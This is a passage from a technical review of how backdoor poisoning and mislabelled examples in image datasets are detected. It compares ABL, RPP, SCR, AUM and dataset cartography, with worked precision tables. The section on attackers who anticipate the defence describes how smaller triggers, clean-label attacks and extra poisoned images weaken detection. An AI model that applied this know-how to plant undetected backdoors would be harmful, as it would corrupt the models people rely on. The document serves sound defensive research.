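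By epoch 4, the network predicts "dog" for both the uncommon breed and the mislabelled bird, so training error no longer distinguishes them. Their averages differ because other training images affect the scores. Other dogs raise the uncommon breed's "dog" score somewhat, whereas correctly labelled birds keep pulling the prediction for the mislabelled bird towards "bird" until the network memorises its label.

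The cut-off between good and bad AUM values varies from dataset to dataset. To find it, Pleiss and colleagues move a random sample of the training examples into an extra, made-up class. The network can learn these labels only by memorisation, so their AUMs indicate what values to expect for mislabelled examples. The defender removes any remaining example whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the sample's AUMs, then repeats the process with a different sample to check the examples moved in the first run.

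Removing the flagged images and retraining reduced test error on most datasets without added noise:

| Dataset | Images removed | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0% | 31.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3% | 48.6% |
| WebVision50 (images from web searches) | 17.8% | 21.4% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2% | 24.4% |

The method still mistakes some correctly labelled examples for mislabelled ones, because AUM measures how much a label conflicts with similar examples, and a correct label can conflict with them. On CIFAR-100 with 40% random labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. For example, if a dog looks more like a cat than like other dogs, the correctly labelled cats would pull its prediction towards "cat". If its margins were −2, −3, −2 and 2, its AUM would be −1.25, much closer to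 that of the mislabelled bird than to that of the other dog.

When labelling errors follow a pattern, flagging misses mislabelled examples because similar examples with the same wrong label reinforce one another. With 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images lowered error from 43.7% to just 41.3%, whereas training only on the correctly labelled images gave 10.8%.

Pleiss and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results are hard to reconcile with those of Feldman and Zhang. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points when Pleiss and colleagues removed 13% of the images, but fell by 2.5 points when Feldman and Zhang removed at most 2%. Low-AUM images may not be the influential ones. Pleiss and colleagues also used a smaller network, ResNet-32, which may have gained less from memorising rare images. Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100, so it would be easy to check how many of their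 influential images fall below the AUM cut-off.

### Dataset cartography

*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) sorts text examples by confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the given label across epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. The examples below are invented.

| Type of example | Probability of the given label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability |
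|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled. One such example in WinoGrande, a dataset in which a model decides whom a sentence refers to, contrasts Amy's neat handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting but labels Amy as the careless one.

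These examples can still be useful for training. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande and tested it on the dataset's validation set and on a separately collected set of similar problems.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate test set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
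| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

On WinoGrande, the hard-to-learn third was more useful for training than a random third, despite its labelling errors. But WinoGrande favours hard training examples, because its creators checked the labels carefully and filtered the evaluation data to make it more difficult. On MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a model trained on the hard-to-learn third scored 89.5%, compared with 89.8% for a random third. Hard examples can also work poorly on their own. When Swayamdipta and colleagues kept less than a quarter of the data and used only the most ambiguous examples, training failed until they added a few easy ones.

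Discarding only examples with low confidence and low variability would avoid some of the loss of useful data, because it would keep most of the ambiguous examples, which were the most useful third of WinoGrande. But a singleton whose label no other example supports could, like a mislabelled example, have low confidence and low variability until the network memorises it.

### Where the confusion remains

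Later reviews still describe the problem as unsolved. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples from rare groups. According to the 2025 survey, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising singletons, but memorisation may reduce accuracy when the noise rate is high. A defender who doesn't know the noise rate therefore can't tell whether fitting the unexplained examples will improve accuracy.

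*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorisation can help a model combine rare features that it learned separately. If so, discarding a rare example could also hurt predictions outside its own subgroup, on inputs that combine its features with others.

Backdoor defences that discard low-loss examples face a different trade-off, because the clean examples they lose are mostly easy ones with many substitutes. This may be why HARVEY could discard some clean images with so little loss of accuracy. BaDLoss instead discards examples with unusual trajectories, so the clean images it loses are more likely to be rare, and it lowered accuracy by several points. A defence that filters out both high-loss label errors and low-loss backdoors would also have to accept lower accuracy on rare examples.

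## How well loss-based detection holds up in testing

Tests usually report the share of poisoned examples that a detector catches and the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. How many of the flagged examples are really poisoned also depends on the poisoning rate, so a defender who doesn't know whether a dataset is poisoned can't learn much from these results. Li and colleagues designed ABL for this case.

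### Why an accurate detector can flag mostly clean examples

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a dataset of 50,000 examples with 1% poisoned, it catches 475 of the 500 poisoned examples and also flags 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones. That makes 2,950 flagged examples, of which 16% are poisoned. In general, if π is the poisoning rate, *T* the share of poison caught and *F* the share of clean data flagged, isolation precision is

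π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Poisoned examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% | 250 |
| 1% | 475 | 2,475 | 16% | 25 |
| 0.2% | 95 | 2,495 | 4% | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 0% | 0 |

The harm from low precision depends on what the defender does with the flagged examples. Discarding them loses 5% of the clean data, which may be acceptable unless the discarded clean examples are rare ones. A defender who checks them by hand has to look at about six for every poisoned one. If the defender unlearns them, as ABL does, more than four fifths of the unlearned examples have correct labels. To reach a precision of one half at a 1% poisoning rate, this detector would have to flag less than 1% of the clean data.

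AUROC, a common measure of a detector's quality, hides this problem. It is the chance that the detector rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one, counting ties as half. For a detector that gives only a yes-or-no answer, AUROC equals (1 + *T* − *F*)/2. That is 0.95 in every row of the table that contains poison, although precision falls from 68% to 4%. AUPRC, which averages precision over the possible cut-offs, does change with the poisoning rate. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a study of backdoors that an attacker plants by changing only labels, found that several detectors had nearly equal AUROCs but very different AUPRCs.

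### How much damage the missed examples can do

At a 1% poisoning rate, the detector misses 25 poisoned examples, about 0.05% of the examples left after the defender discards the flagged ones. For most attacks, nobody seems to have published a success rate at so low a poisoning rate, but the Narcissus attack was designed to work with 25 images on CIFAR-10. Results at slightly higher rates vary widely. The table's figures come from *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) for the two BadNets rows, *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) for BAAT, and *IBD-PSC* (2024) for WaNet. BAAT is a clean-label attack that uses an attribute of the pictured object as its trigger.

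| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, very unbalanced MNIST | 18 | 0.3% | above 95% |
| BAAT, CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | above 80% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.3% | 100% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 28.6% |

Missing 25 poisoned images would therefore be harmless with WaNet but might let some other attacks succeed. Results for the same attack can also differ across studies. With a tenth of the target class poisoned, the wave-pattern attack SIG had an ASR of 48.18% in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), while Yang and colleagues report more than 80% on CIFAR-10 at that share.

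The poisoned examples that detection misses are the ones that look most like clean data. Some of them may do little to teach the trigger, as Gao and colleagues found for many of the WaNet images that Telltale missed, or they may be the most dangerous ones. The only way to find out is to train a new network on the remaining data and measure its ASR.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* retrained the network after each detector had removed the same number of examples. In two of four comparisons, the detector that scored better on the usual metric left an attack success rate more than twice the other's. One method's detection score peaked at a particular setting, but the retrained network kept getting safer beyond it, so a defender tuning by the score would have stopped too soon.

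### Independent tests of ABL

Most published results for a defence come from its inventors or from people promoting a rival. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, proposed no defence of their own. They read 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences, then ran 16 defences, including ABL, against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They used four kinds of network and more than 3,000 runs. Their results for ABL, averaged over networks and attacks, are poor:

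| Images poisoned | CIFAR-100: accuracy | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.9% | 69.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 70.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 1% | 64.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 53.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 17.9% | 0.1% | 100.0% |

Without a defence, average accuracy on poisoned CIFAR-100 was about 70% to 80%, depending on the attack, and every network on poisoned ImageNet stayed above 63%. ABL therefore harmed ordinary performance much more than the poison did.

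The zeros in the last column are not successes. A network that gives every ImageNet image the same one of the 1,000 labels has an accuracy of 0.1%. Its ASR is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% otherwise. The 33.3% would fit a mixture of these two outcomes.

The cause of the collapse is less clear. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its published default settings, which they acknowledge probably underestimates several of them. A defender would notice an accuracy of 0.1% immediately and try other settings. Oddly, the results on unpoisoned data almost exactly match the accuracy of undefended networks, although ABL should unlearn 1% of the examples whether or not any are poisoned. The collapse may be partly due to the implementation. At the least, it shows that settings that worked on CIFAR-10 and on a 12-class subset of ImageNet do not carry over to 1,000 classes.

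The defences that don't rely on training loss were also unreliable. Neural attention distillation was among the best on CIFAR-100 but reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1%. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset before training, was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with about 71% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 1.4%, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only about 12%. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 test ten times, ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, so a single run is weak evidence of how well a defence works.

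Their survey helps explain why published results look so much better:

- More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet.
- BadNets and Blend, both from 2017, were the most common attacks, and none of the five most common was newer than 2021. Clean-label attacks were rare.
- About 42% of the papers did not consider an attacker who knows about the defence.
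- Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a model that has no backdoor.
- Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

Testing at too narrow a range of poisoning rates can also mislead. *BackdoorBench* ran 11,492 evaluations, covering 12 attacks and 16 defences at five poisoning rates. In its results for the label-consistent attack, ABL had perfect precision at a 10% poisoning rate but failed completely at 5%, a failure that a paper testing only at 10% would have missed.

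None of these comparisons includes BaDLoss, Telltale or HARVEY, so the independent evidence on low-loss detection is almost entirely about one method from 2021.

### Unbalanced datasets

Lin and colleagues tested ABL purely as a detector on CIFAR-10 while evaluating their own competing method, RPP. Their tests covered ten attacks, each with an ASR above 90%. When classes were the same size, ABL caught between 79% and 90% of the poisoned images from BadNets, Blend, Trojan, SIG and WaNet. It caught only 20.3% from Sleeper Agent, a clean-label attack, and 1.8% from Narcissus. In the Narcissus test it also flagged 2.8% of the clean images, so picking images at random would have worked slightly better. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that the loss on Narcissus images stays above the loss on clean images.

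ABL performed much worse when the attacker targeted a class that was larger than the other nine. The table gives the average share of poison caught, calculated from the individual results for the ten attacks. IBD-PSC is a detector that checks whether a prediction stays the same when the defender scales up some of the network's parameters.

| Size of the largest class relative to each other class | ABL | IBD-PSC | RPP | Clean images flagged by RPP |
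|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60.6% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 times | 20.7% | 86.9% | 91.2% | 10.8% |
| 10 times | 5.7% | 78.8% | 86.1% | 10.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 62.7% | 71.3% | 13.2% |
| 200 times | 0% | 43.2% | 59.2% | 13.0% |

ABL probably declined because a network trained on unbalanced data soon learns to favour the largest class, which gives clean images of that class a low loss without any trigger. These images then fill the list of suspects. Surprisingly, ABL's average fell by two thirds even when the largest class was only twice the size of the others, or 18% of the dataset. ABL doesn't need to catch every poisoned image, but if it catches close to none, it has almost nothing to unlearn.

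Dataset imbalance also helps the attacker. Lin and colleagues held the number of poisoned images constant and found that BadNets had a higher attack success rate on MNIST the more unbalanced the dataset was.

RPP measures how stable a prediction is instead of how low its loss is. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then adds random noise to each image and measures the largest change in any class probability, averaged over three tries. An effective trigger keeps forcing the attacker's label despite the noise, so predictions for poisoned images should change least. The defender computes the same score for 100 trusted images and flags any training image that scores below roughly their 5th percentile. The method doesn't depend on the order of learning, but the network must have learned the backdoor. For BadNets on balanced data, RPP caught 88.1% of the poisoned images after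 20 epochs and 98.5% after 100.

In theory, this threshold limits the expected share of clean images flagged to 5% plus 1/101, or about 6%. The measured share averaged 9.1% on balanced data and reached 19.6% for Narcissus. The limit holds only if the trusted images behave like the clean ones under inspection. The network has trained on the images under inspection. If it hasn't also trained on the trusted ones, it will probably be more confident and more stable on the inspected images, which would make the clean ones among them look suspicious.

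Lin and colleagues also present RPP as *certified*, meaning that it is guaranteed to detect any trigger above a certain size. But their proof doesn't show that a large trigger is always detected. They assume a small change under noise, which detection requires, and deduce that the trigger must be large.

RPP finds far more of the poisoned examples than ABL does. But at a poisoning rate of 1%, its average figures for balanced data would give a precision of just under 10%, so most of the examples it flags would be clean.

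### Attackers who anticipate the defence

An attacker who knows which signal a defender will use can try to weaken it. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* reports that its ranking of detectors reverses once the attacker knows which one the defender is running. Defenders reply, as Li and colleagues did for ABL, that making a trigger less conspicuous should also make it weaker.

Lin and colleagues measured part of the trade-off for triggers that change the image less. They kept nine kinds of trigger below a fixed size and poisoned 0.3% of MNIST. ASR was between 13.8% and 35.8% on balanced data, and between 21.8% and 55.1% on the most unbalanced version. Smaller triggers were weaker at this poisoning rate.

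But the attacker can compensate by poisoning more images. On CIFAR-10, a small BadNets trigger still had an ASR above 90% when 10% of the images carried it. In the two-feature model, raising the poisoned share from 0.3% to 10% would make up for a trigger nearly six times weaker. Against the small-trigger attack, RPP caught 99.7% of the poison on balanced data but only 46.5% on the most unbalanced data, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary trigger on the same data. A second attack, which aimed to make predictions on poisoned images less stable, lowered the share caught to 90.0% on balanced data and 59.7% on the most unbalanced.

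Evading loss-based detection lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but attackers can make up for this by adding more poisoned examples. How many they can add depends on how much of the dataset they control. An attacker who contributes a tenth of the data can add plenty, but one who can plant only 50 images has little room to compensate.

These measurements concern stability under noise. The evidence on training loss is indirect and mostly goes against the defenders' argument. All ten attacks in the balanced test had an ASR above 90%, yet the share of poison that ABL caught ranged from 1.8% to 90.2% across them. Two of the attacks were versions of a patch attack and a blending attack adapted to hide in a network's internal features. ABL caught about half of their poison, compared with 86.4% for BadNets and 90.2% for Blend. An attack can evidently be strong without producing an unusually low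 loss. None of these studies measured the trade-off for training loss directly, which would require weakening one trigger at a fixed poisoning rate and recording both ASR and the share of poison that ABL catches.

### Comparing each image with clean ones

Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR, looks for something that poisoned images share and clean images of the same class lack. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and takes each image's internal features *h* from a late layer. SCR then rebuilds these features as closely as it can from those of 30 trusted images with the same label, using weights αⱼ that are never negative and add up to 1. What is left over is the residual:

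*r* = *h* − Σⱼ αⱼ*h*ⱼ

Here is an invented case with three features and two trusted images, whose features are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0):

| Image | Features | Closest reconstruction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Poisoned | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Poisoned | (1, 3, 2) | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Clean but unusual | (1, 3, −2) | (1, 3, 0) | (0, 0, −2) |

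The unusual clean image has a residual as large as those of the poisoned images, but it points in a different direction. SCR finds classes where many residuals shift in the same direction, much more strongly than in a typical class. Within those classes, it flags the images that lie far along that direction. When Yang and colleagues used the size of the residual instead, the share of poison caught fell from 99.7% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.9% to 16.0% on CIFAR-100. Rare clean images probably contributed to this drop, as they do in loss-based detection.

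Over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, SCR caught an average of at least 99.7% of the poison. It wrongly flagged 1.96%, 0.43% and 0.23% of the clean images respectively. The best average among eight other detectors was 87.0%. Unlike many papers, this one also reports what happened after retraining:

| Dataset | ASR after removing SCR's suspects | ASR after removing random images | Accuracy on the target class, SCR | Accuracy on the target class, all poison removed exactly |
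|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.54% | 93.56% | 92.95% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.08% | 66.52% | 86.33% | 89.89% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.12% | 59.59% | 85.78% | 88.22% |

SCR also removed nothing from the three unpoisoned datasets, because no class passed its first test. Without that test, it would have flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean images. The test therefore handles the base-rate problem well for a defender whose data are probably clean.

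The base rate still matters on poisoned data. When BadNets poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, SCR caught 98.2% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.02% of the clean ones, so only about half of the flagged images were poisoned. The mistakes are also concentrated in the target class. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR flagged 0.23% of the clean images, which is about 230, and each class has only 500. If nearly all of these are in the target class, SCR discards almost half of that class's clean images, which would explain the lower accuracy on it.

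These results come from SCR's own developers, who did not compare it with any detector that looks for low loss. They also left out attacks with an ASR below 80%. SCR assumes a single target class, so an attack with many target classes might get past its first test. Unlike ABL, SCR also needs trusted data, and a lot of it when there are many classes. At 30 images per class, Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes require 6,000 images, or 6% of the training set.

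### Whether combining signals helps

Two detectors that make unrelated mistakes can work much better together than either does alone. Suppose each catches 95% of the poisoned examples and flags 5% of the clean ones, again in a dataset of 50,000 examples with 1% poisoned.

| Rule | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Poisoned examples missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 475 | 2,475 | 16% | 25 |
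| Flag only if both agree | 451 | 124 | 78% | 49 |
| Flag if either does | 499 | 4,826 | 9% | 1 |

Requiring both detectors to agree suits a defence like ABL, which needs a small, accurate set of examples to unlearn. For a defender who discards suspect examples and retrains, it makes more sense to flag anything that either detector picks out. In practice the gains would be smaller, because both detectors can wrongly flag a rare clean example or miss a subtle trigger.

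SCR already works this way in part, since an image must belong to a suspicious class and have a suspicious residual. Some evidence also comes from a method that changes training to help a detector. The detector, Beatrix, looks for abnormal patterns in a network's internal features. SAM-Beatrix applies it to a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of the loss surface and is meant to strengthen the backdoor's effect on those features. In Yang and colleagues' tests, this raised the average share of poison caught from 37.4% to 68.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 53.7% to 77.8% on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average rose by only two percentage points, and the share caught for the Blend attack fell from 96.2% to 72.8%.

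Nobody seems to have tested training loss together with residuals or stability under noise on the same poisoned data. Adding loss would take little extra computation, because RPP and SCR already train a network on the suspect data and could record each example's loss during training. It would probably add little against Narcissus, where low loss did no better than chance. It might help most on balanced data with a conspicuous trigger, but RPP and SCR already catch nearly all the poison there, so at most it could reduce the number of clean images they flag.
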